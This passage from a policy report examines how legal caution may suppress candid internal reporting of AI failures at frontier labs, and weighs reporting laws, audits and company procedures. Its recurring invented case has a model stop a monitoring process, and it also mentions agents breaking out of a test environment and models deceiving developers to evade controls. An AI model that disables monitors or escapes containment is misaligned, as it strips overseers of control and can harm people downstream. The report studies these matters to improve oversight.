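The number of staff flags would halve if failures halved or if staff flagged half as many of them, but the share of logged events that staff also flag would fall only in the second case. With 120 logged events, a drop from 40 to 20 also flagged by staff would rarely happen by chance, but a drop from 40 to 30 easily could.

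Even a real fall in the share wouldn't show that lawyers caused it, because staff might have noticed fewer failures. Access records could help separate the two explanations. If engineers opened the relevant logs as often as before but wrote half as many tickets, they probably saw the failures and didn't write them up.

The method has worked well for deaths at work in Norway. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) found 171 deaths in the labor inspectorate's register, 141 in the national mortality register and 98 in both. The formula gives 171 × 141 / 98, or 246 deaths, the same number the researchers found by searching four registers. The agreement is partly luck, since another pair of registers gave 265 and some deaths may be missing from all four. The law required employers to report these deaths to the inspectorate,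 but its register contained only 70 percent of the 246.

The Norwegian researchers could match records by personal identification number. A lab would need a similar shared identifier, such as a run number on every log and ticket. Without one, an analyst might count one event described twice as two events, which would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too high.

Separate estimates for mild and serious failures would also help. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, estimated that 18.1 percent of injuries that needed no specialist or hospital care went unreported, compared with 3.4 percent of those that put someone in hospital. If people at an AI lab behaved the same way, they would report a smaller share of mild failures than of serious ones. Legal filtering would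 mainly affect failures close to a reporting trigger, so a lower reporting rate for serious failures than for mild ones would be a warning sign. Workers with the least secure jobs also under-reported more (22.6 percent, against 15.0 percent for those with secure jobs), which is a reason to analyze contractors separately.

### When the two records depend on each other

The formula assumes that the monitors are equally likely to catch an event whether or not staff flag it. It also assumes that within each record, every event has the same chance of being included. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses police crash reports to count harm to pregnant women, names these as the two assumptions that fail most often.

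At an AI lab, both would probably fail. Staff often look at an event because a monitor alerted them to it, and blatant failures are easy for both staff and monitors to catch. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If there were another 160 failures too subtle for staff or monitors to catch, the formula would still give 240, but the true total would be 400, and staff would have flagged a fifth of the failures instead of a third. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that its monitor of internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and others besides. With records like these, the formula would imply that the monitor had missed nothing, even if the same subtle failures were missing from both records.

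Dependence can also push the estimate the other way. Suppose a manager tells staff not to write tickets about events the monitors have already logged, and staff drop 20 of the 40 duplicates. Staff now flag 60 events, 20 of which appear in both records, so the estimated total rises to 360 and the estimated staff share falls to 17 percent. There are still only 240 failures, so the true share is 25 percent, and the effect of this harmless instruction would look much like legal filtering.

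If the dependence stays about the same from year to year, a fall in the share is still informative even though the share itself is inaccurate. A third record helps check this. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used the method, strongly recommends at least three sources. At a lab, the third could be user complaints or a sample of logs that outside evaluators read.

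Evaluators could also check a random sample of runs that nobody flagged, which would avoid the overlap calculation. If they read 500 out of 50,000 such runs and found two evasions, they would estimate that staff and monitors had missed 200. With only two finds, the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 700.

Another method needs only the staff reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeat reports of the same problem to estimate how readily residents report problems to their city. If four engineers used to write tickets about the same recurring failure before someone fixed it, and now only one does, the others may have become more reluctant to report, or they may have searched the tracker first and found a colleague's ticket.

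### Before and after the laws

Researchers could use the laws' different start dates to look for their influence. The EU's duties took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's 72-hour deadline and a similar one in Illinois take effect in January 2027, and Illinois adds audits in January 2028.

At each date, a researcher would compare the share of failures that staff flag in two groups: those close to a reporting trigger, such as deceptive model behavior, and those that could never be reportable, such as wrong sums. Suppose the share falls from 33 to 17 percent in the first group and from 40 to 38 percent in the second. The first fell by 16 points and the second by 2, so the law might account for the 14-point difference. If lawyers had made staff cautious about every ticket, both shares would fall, and the comparison would underestimate the law's effect.

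A more specific check will be possible in January 2027, when New York's and Illinois' reasonable-belief tests begin to apply. A company may be able to put off California's deadline by rating a ticket slowly, but this will help much less under the new tests. If companies have been delaying ratings for legal reasons, they should start rating tickets faster that month. Companies that simply have to work faster should do so too, so it would be useful to compare the change with any change for tickets that nobody could think reportable.

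Almost all of these laws cover the same companies, which makes it hard to find developers for comparison. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too if it develops, deploys or operates a model there. An incident at such a company isn't tied to one state, so a researcher can't compare the company's California tickets with its New York tickets. Smaller frontier developers, which face no fine under SB 53, would make an imperfect comparison group because they also have fewer lawyers and attract fewer lawsuits.

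There are also very few companies to compare. If a lottery placed three of six developers under a reporting law, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if all three did worse than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The actual laws weren't assigned by lottery and cover nearly every developer at once.

The effects of the laws would be hard to separate from those of other events. If OpenAI's staff write fewer flags in early 2027, New York's deadline might be the reason, but so might the dismissals in October 2026 or the lawsuit California filed in November. A study would also need tickets and chats from before each law took effect, and companies may already have deleted some of them.

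### Who could get the data

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, independent auditors check whether a large developer complies with the section on safety frameworks. A different section covers incident reports, so the auditors have no explicit mandate to decide whether the company should have reported a particular ticket.

The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail. If the company promised in its framework that staff would rate every flag within two days, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the dates when flags were raised and rated.

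Auditors in Illinois can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can stop them from taking notes, copying documents or taking documents off the premises. That would make it very difficult to match hundreds of tickets with monitor logs. However, the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings.

California has no such audit yet. Random Lengths News reports that the state's November proposals would require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, but its report doesn't mention access to tickets.

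The EU's AI Office may be best placed to get comparable figures, because it can demand information from every developer with duties under Article 55. It could ask all of them for the same data, such as how many flags they received each month and how long each rating took. A company might object that this data isn't strictly necessary to check its compliance.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic could probably do the most detailed work, including capture-recapture, since it can use many of the company's internal tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for similar arrangements across the industry, in which independent experts review confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. But findings from one company with unusually open terms wouldn't show what happens at the others.

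A board can order any of these studies without asking a regulator. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes incident response and escalation among the subjects on which internal auditors could give assurance to a board. Directors can generally read their company's privileged documents without endangering the privilege, because the company is the lawyer's client. But the Delaware cases on ignored red flags also give directors a reason not to look for problems.

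### What privilege and redaction would hide

Privilege blocks everyone except the board from seeing the most useful material. An auditor has to read a thread with counsel to know whether it contains a real legal question, but the company may claim that the thread is privileged. It may claim the same for drafts that an engineer sent to a lawyer for advice. The Illinois act has no provision on privilege, so it neither requires developers to show auditors such messages nor protects the privilege if they do.

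Suppose an auditor asks for 130 tickets close to a reporting trigger and the company withholds 30 as privileged. The auditor finds that someone softened five of the other 100. The share of all 130 tickets that were softened could be from 4 percent, if none of the withheld tickets were, to 27 percent, if all of them were. Lawyers are more likely to have worked on the withheld tickets, so the true share is probably above the 5 percent the auditor observed.

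An auditor can look for signs of legal filtering by asking for information about incident tickets instead of their contents. A company can usually say when someone edited a ticket, how long each version was, how many people could open it and when a lawyer joined the thread without revealing legal advice. These details could show, for example, that a ticket shrank from 300 words to 40 on the day a lawyer joined, but not which words were removed.

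Redaction limits what the public and sometimes the state can see. Illinois' agency and Attorney General receive the audit report with the company's redactions, and the company may still redact it if they request access later. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must also keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so an investigator with a subpoena might still obtain it.

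A report without redactions can also leave out most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions on which the company had asked METR to comment, but relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the staff survey. If a developer published only the statement that its lawyers had lowered 4 percent of severity ratings, the document would contain no redactions, but readers couldn't check the figure.

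## Rules and procedures that could protect candor

Most current proposals on AI incidents would require developers to report more of them. Few address how a wider duty would affect the reports staff write to one another, so anyone who wants to prevent legal filtering has to borrow ideas from other industries.

Governments can use incident reports to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try to do both, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. A company will volunteer less to an agency that can fine it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and enforcement.

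### The FRONTIER bill and other proposals

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers would have to be reported even if they caused no harm: someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls (except in a test designed to elicit such deception). The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified, if breaking out of a test environment counts as a loss of control.

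The report could be as short as California's. The bill requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves further details to later regulations. The department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it couldn't demand documents about an incident. The bill has no whistleblower title, although the discussion draft that preceded it had one.

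The House has not voted on the bill, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not released the text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on. If the bill hasn't passed by January, when Democrats take control of the House, someone will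 have to reintroduce it.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore not cover either the Hugging Face intrusion or the invented case of the model that stopped a monitoring script.

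OpenAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 mostly concern detecting incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the state to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI has separately asked Congress for national requirements that include "clear incident-reporting rules".

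Ziosi and co-authors, in the Carnegie Endowment's November report, list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Officials may well take notice, since one of the co-authors now works at Cal OES. Another has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

| Proposal | Events that companies would report | Timing | What it leaves open for internal reporting |
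|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Weight theft, loss of control and deception, even without harm | 72 hours | Protection for staff who speak up |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Most failures that red teams find |
| Arnold and Llerena | Unexpected behavior, dangerous capabilities, safety and security failures | Brief notice first, full report later | Lawsuits over what the reports contain |
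| Wei and Heim | Severe harm by law, near misses mostly by choice | Early report, amended later | How to get AI companies to take part |

### Triggers that staff can observe

A reporting law can name events that an engineer can see in a log, such as a model stopping a monitoring process without being told to. SB 53 instead uses conclusions such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. Whether behavior is "unexpected" is still a matter of opinion, and a company could claim to have expected almost anything. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to be able to refine the definitions, and regulators could do so by listing concrete examples.

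Observable reporting triggers would make it harder to read a definition narrowly or leave a ticket "under review". The best evidence for them comes from data breach law, where complaints fell in states that closed the loophole for encrypted data. Only some of FRONTIER's triggers are observable. A log may show that someone copied the weights, but lawyers could still argue about whether a model deceived anyone.

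Simple triggers also catch more events, and Wei and Heim warn that reports of doubtful use can swamp an agency. Staff at the invented developer flag 5,000 problems a year, 150 of which involve a model that seems to have deceived someone or evaded a control. If all 150 became reportable, five such developers would file 750 reports a year. An official who spent a day on each would need more than three years of working days, and might still miss an important one. Injured people would lose nothing, since more records would exist. But lawyers would have 150 tickets a year, instead of three, whose dates could prove a report was late. A wider trigger could therefore spread legal filtering unless something else protects what staff write.

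### A short notice first, the analysis later

The company could first send a short notice giving the time, the model and the observed event, and explain the cause later. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide early whether to respond while engineers keep investigating. Arnold and Llerena suggest it for cases where writing a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They would also allow more time for many events that FRONTIER would require companies to report within 72 hours, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion.

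A notice of this kind gives lawyers less to soften, because it contains no theory about what the model was doing. It also removes an excuse for delay, since nobody has to finish an investigation before filing. For this to work, the notice must not require an explanation of why the event qualifies. SB 53 and FRONTIER both require one. The European Code of Practice already uses staged reports, but no published comparison shows what staff at its signatories wrote before and after staged reporting began.

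Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a plaintiff could present an honest correction as a change of story. Lawmakers could specify that a prompt correction doesn't count as an admission. The greater risk to accountability is that a company never sends a second report. Arnold and Llerena would have companies send it once they have resolved the event or when officials ask. Because companies decide when an event is resolved, the law would also need a fixed deadline.

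### Use protection for prompt reports

Lawmakers could bar anyone from using a report to fine or sue a company that filed it promptly, unless the company had been reckless or had concealed something.

Congress has already written protections like these for reports of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in fields such as energy and banking to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Plaintiffs can't use the report, or any document the company created solely to prepare it, in court, and regulators generally can't base a penalty on information they got only from the report. Everything else stays open to discovery in litigation. The agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the rules that put the reporting duty into effect, so lawmakers could copy the act's wording but have little evidence of how it works in practice.

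The same rule for AI would make companies less afraid to file frank reports. It would do little for internal flags like the red-teamer's ticket in the monitor case, which she wrote for engineers and not to prepare a report. Anyone who sued could still obtain that ticket. To change how lawyers handle tickets, lawmakers would have to protect the tickets too, and injured people would then lose evidence.

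How bad that trade would be depends on how much filtering there is now. Take 1,000 failures like the one in the monitor case. Suppose that 2 percent later cause an accident if staff write a frank ticket, and 3 percent if they don't, because engineers fix fewer of the causes. Suppose the people hurt in an accident recover $500 million if they can use a frank ticket in court and $300 million otherwise. Suppose full protection would lead staff to write a frank ticket every time but would keep them all out of court.

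| | If staff now write 800 frank tickets | If staff now write 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without protection | 22 | 28 |
| Accidents with protection | 20 | 20 |
| Accidents prevented | 2 | 8 |
| Accidents whose victims lose $200 million each | 16 | 4 |
| Damages lost for each accident prevented | $1.6 billion | $100 million |

These figures are invented, and a real protection probably wouldn't produce a ticket every time. But they show that protecting tickets isn't worthwhile if most staff already write plainly, and is much more worthwhile if few do. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth at AI labs.

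Evidence from other fields favors some protection, but aviation's successes mainly involve people who feared for their own jobs or licenses, while a company developing AI mostly fears lawsuits. Exceptions for recklessness are also difficult to apply, because victims may need the protected tickets to prove that the company was reckless. A judge could read the tickets privately first, as a magistrate did with OpenAI's messages about deleted books, but companies would then be less certain of their protection, and their lawyers would probably keep editing the tickets.

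### Protecting analysis but not facts

In US lawsuits for damages after an air crash, no one may use the accident report in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives its view of the cause, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would keep logs, commands, model versions and time stamps available to plaintiffs but protect engineers' later explanations of why the model did what it did.

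This rule is aimed at lawyers' practice of moving discussion to the phone or having engineers report only to counsel during an investigation. The interviews with breach lawyers suggest it could help, since they gave fear of discovery as a main reason for avoiding written reports. Victims would have to pay their own experts to work out the cause, but they would still have the raw material.

The red-teamer's "it looks deliberate" is hard to classify as either fact or analysis. It is an interpretation, but a plaintiff would want it mainly to prove that someone had warned the company on a certain date. One workable rule would protect only analysis that engineers write after the first notice, in a separate document. Her ticket would then stay open to discovery, but the rule wouldn't stop a lawyer from softening it. The rule would also have to leave facts unprotected even when they appear in a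 protected document, because otherwise companies would record them only there.

### A confidential channel for near misses

A near-miss channel lets staff or companies report a dangerous failure that hurt nobody, without fear of a penalty. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A law that covers only serious harm would miss nearly all of those events. At an AI lab, the channel would give people a reason to write up failures far below any legal reporting threshold.

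Wei and Heim expect companies to trust the reporting channel more if a body without enforcement powers runs it, as NASA does for pilots. They add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that make it look bad. FRONTIER would instead let developers and the public report incidents confidentially to the department that could switch off the developer's model.

But confidentiality and a trusted operator aren't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the pilots' system for railroads and also chose NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions to help run such a program. Access to other companies' reports might attract some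 developers, as it attracts companies to NTSB investigations.

The operator also needs a secure legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that began investigating major hacks in 2022, had no statute of its own. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded it in January 2025, while the panel was examining a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks.

The channel weakens accountability in one respect, because its operator may learn about a dangerous pattern and be unable to punish anyone for it. Victims would not get the submissions either, but they would lose little if the law also said that reporting an incident to the channel doesn't replace a report the company owes the state or protect the company's own records.

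### Minimum tests and regular summaries

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments that companies must report on, to keep companies from avoiding bad news by testing less. They also favor periodic reports, partly because METR has argued that a fixed schedule removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. Companies could pool and anonymize their findings, so that none would suffer for testing more thoroughly than its rivals.

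OpenAI's monitoring proposal would serve a similar purpose. A developer that had to monitor its test runs couldn't easily claim that nobody had read the logs. But OpenAI says its own new safeguards have meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI argued similarly against state rules in 2025, writing that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. The objection is much weaker if the new duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as many of SB 53's duties do.

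There is no direct evidence that minimum tests make internal reports franker. They do limit how much a company can gain by not looking for failures, though a fixed list of tests will go out of date unless regulators can revise it. Aggregated summaries have a clearer drawback because they hide which developer had the failures. If six developers together report 12 deceptive models, all 12 could come from one of them. Officials who need to know which one would need a way to ask, and an injured person would learn nothing from the total.

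### Heavier penalties for hiding a failure than for having one

If the fine for concealment is much larger than any fine for the incident, a company gains by reporting the incident. In the earlier invented calculation, a company saved $3 million by having no record of a reportable failure, even after paying California's maximum fine. If the state could prove concealment in one case out of 20, an extra penalty of $60 million would cancel that saving. H.R. 9917 would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, which could add up to $60 million in a month if a court counted every day the report was missing.

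Such a penalty would deter relabeling, false reports and deliberately late ones. It would have less effect on softened wording, because it is hard to prove that a mild sentence is dishonest, and no effect on failures that nobody recorded. Experience with American carmakers is mixed. Since 2000, anyone who misleads the road safety regulator about a defect that kills or seriously injures people has risked up to 15 years in prison. People who didn't know that their silence would lead to such an accident can escape punishment by correcting the record within a reasonable time. General Motors still kept a deadly ignition switch defect from the regulator for well over a year, and paid $900 million in 2015 to resolve the criminal case.

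A heavier penalty for concealment would not hurt victims, and proof of concealment could help their claims. But if an engineer who misjudged a log could be prosecuted for concealment, engineers would want to consult a lawyer before writing anything. Lawmakers could limit the penalty to people who decide what the company reports and who know that the report is false or missing.

### Protection for more staff

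In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the other bills. It would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. In June Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House version of Grassley's act (H.R. 3460) has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

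Sayidali and colleagues find three gaps in these bills. The bills would make a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but only after the person has spoken and the company has tried to enforce the agreement. By contrast, under an SEC rule, a financial company breaks the law merely by imposing such an agreement, and one firm paid an $18 million penalty in fiscal year 2024. The bills also leave out unpaid outside red-teamers, whose access a lab can revoke if it dislikes what they find. It is also unclear whether the bills would stop a company from taking back equity, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than the job.

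Wider protection for staff who report failures is meant to reduce the fear that makes them write less, and to counter attempts to keep a failure within a small group. It would probably have only a modest effect on everyday candor, because the bills protect warnings to managers and the authorities only when they concern serious dangers. A ticket about one monitor that stopped running may not qualify. Lawmakers could go further and protect any good-faith internal report about a model's behavior. Injured people would keep all their evidence and might gain witnesses. The main drawbacks would be for companies, which would face more disputes over dismissals and a greater risk that someone reveals trade secrets in the name of safety.

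### What companies can do themselves

A developer can change how it handles tickets without a new law. No published study has tested the following procedures at an AI lab, so the case for them rests mostly on failures elsewhere.

The most important rule is that staff should file the incident ticket before they call the legal team, so that counsel can't shape the first account. The ticket also gives the company a reliable date if someone later asks when it knew about the failure. But the company can't stop a careless sentence before it enters the record.

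Lawyers would not be allowed to edit, close or approve an entry, but they could ask an engineer to add a dated comment to a guess in it, such as "the log shows the command but not why the model ran it". A correction next to the original guess helps engineers, and may help the company in court by showing that it took the claim seriously and checked it. Legal advice would go in a separate message, where privilege can protect it.

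The tracking system should keep every version of a ticket. Without such a rule, wording can be softened as it was at General Motors, where a 2008 presentation advised engineers to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect" and listed "deathtrap" among the words to avoid. The advice would have made defects harder for engineers to find in old files, though nobody has shown that it delayed the ignition switch recall. Keeping the original wording does expose the company to legal risk, because plaintiffs can read it too. Dangerous technical details can go in a restricted attachment, with a note in the ticket that it exists.

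Someone should also sign a short written reason for every decision not to escalate a flag that reaches the safety lead. If there were 150 such decisions a year and each reason took ten minutes to write, this would take 25 hours a year. Written reasons make slow or narrow readings visible, and they protect an executive who made a reasonable judgment that later proved wrong. But they also create new evidence for anyone who sues, so lawyers may prefer standard phrases, and a file in which all 150 decisions cite "testing context" would be of little use.

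Staff need a way to take the hardest disagreements to the board without going through the lawyers or managers whose decision they dispute. Boards could also read a random sample of original tickets every quarter, because a summary can hide softened wording. Reading the tickets and acting on them would also give directors a good defense if shareholders sued them for ignoring warnings.

Finally, staff need to know what they may tell outside experts. A useful policy would name the approved organizations and channels, list the categories of information that staff can't share, and designate someone to answer questions within a day or two. It should apply to ordinary researchers as well as those who manage formal evaluations. OpenAI's dismissed researchers asked for this kind of clarity, and Anthropic's terms for METR provide some of it. Such a policy would raise the risk of leaks. If the list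 of forbidden topics is long, it could also prevent the conversations that safety researchers most need to have.

### The monitor case under a weak and a strong design

Under a weak design, the red-teamer finds the command in the log and phones the legal team before she writes anything, as the company's policy requires. Counsel suggests waiting for the facts. Four days later, she fills in a form that has no space for her opinion and enters "monitoring stopped during task". On a call, counsel and an executive agree that the model was under test without recording their reasons, and the company never tells the state.

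Months after release, the model stops a monitoring process at a water utility and ruins the control system. An engineer searches the tracker for models that disabled monitors and finds nothing. The utility sues. The only internal record from before the accident is a form about a monitor that stopped.

Under well-designed rules, an employee files a ticket saying that the model killed the monitor and that it looks deliberate. The tracker saves this original version. At counsel's request, an engineer adds a note that the log doesn't show why the model did this. The law lists "a model stops a monitoring process without instruction" as a reportable event, so the safety lead doesn't have to decide whether the model was being deceptive. Within 72 hours, the company sends the state a five-line report that doesn't speculate about the cause.

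The engineers then spend two weeks on an analysis that plaintiffs can't obtain. They find two earlier runs in which the model treated a monitor as wasted processor time. They move the monitor to an account that the model can't control, and the company warns customers to do the same. If the utility ignores the warning and the accident still happens, the utility can use the ticket, the log and the notice in court, but not the analysis.

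The strong design could still fail if the red-teamer never opens the log, or if counsel phones her before she files, whatever the policy says. It could also fail if the notice is the company's 140th that year and an official doesn't read it.

### Measures that conflict

Limits on how reports can be used conflict most directly with liability, because both concern the same documents. A frank ticket about an accident can help engineers prevent another one, but it can also be the best evidence for the people who were hurt. Wei and Heim's proposal for separate learning and enforcement systems avoids part of the problem, since the learning system can be non-punitive while enforcement continues alongside it. The proposal doesn't help when an engineer writes a single ticket that is relevant to both systems.

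Giving up enforcement would also weaken developers' incentive to be careful, because they could escape all consequences by filing promptly. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

Other conflicts are easier to manage. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with federal agencies and close allies, which would get the information to someone who can act on it. But each new recipient makes a promise of confidentiality less believable, unless the use protection binds the recipients too. Heavy penalties for concealment can undermine a just culture if they apply to ordinary engineers. Wide triggers give lawyers a reason to read many more tickets, so they work badly without some protection for what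 staff write.

Trahan's rewritten bill would let states keep laws that are "more protective" than the federal one. If a state gave prompt reports a use protection, courts might have to decide whether its law was more protective or less. The protection might lead to franker reports and safer models, but it would also make companies harder to punish.

Several measures take nothing away from injured people, so lawmakers could adopt them without knowing how common filtering is. These are observable triggers, short first notices, minimum tests, penalties for concealment, wider staff protection and a rule that companies keep original tickets. A protection limited to later analysis would disadvantage victims slightly, but the experience with data breaches gives a fair reason to try it. The case for shielding the tickets themselves depends on how common filtering is, which nobody knows, so lawmakers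 would do better to measure it before they take that evidence away from people who may need it.
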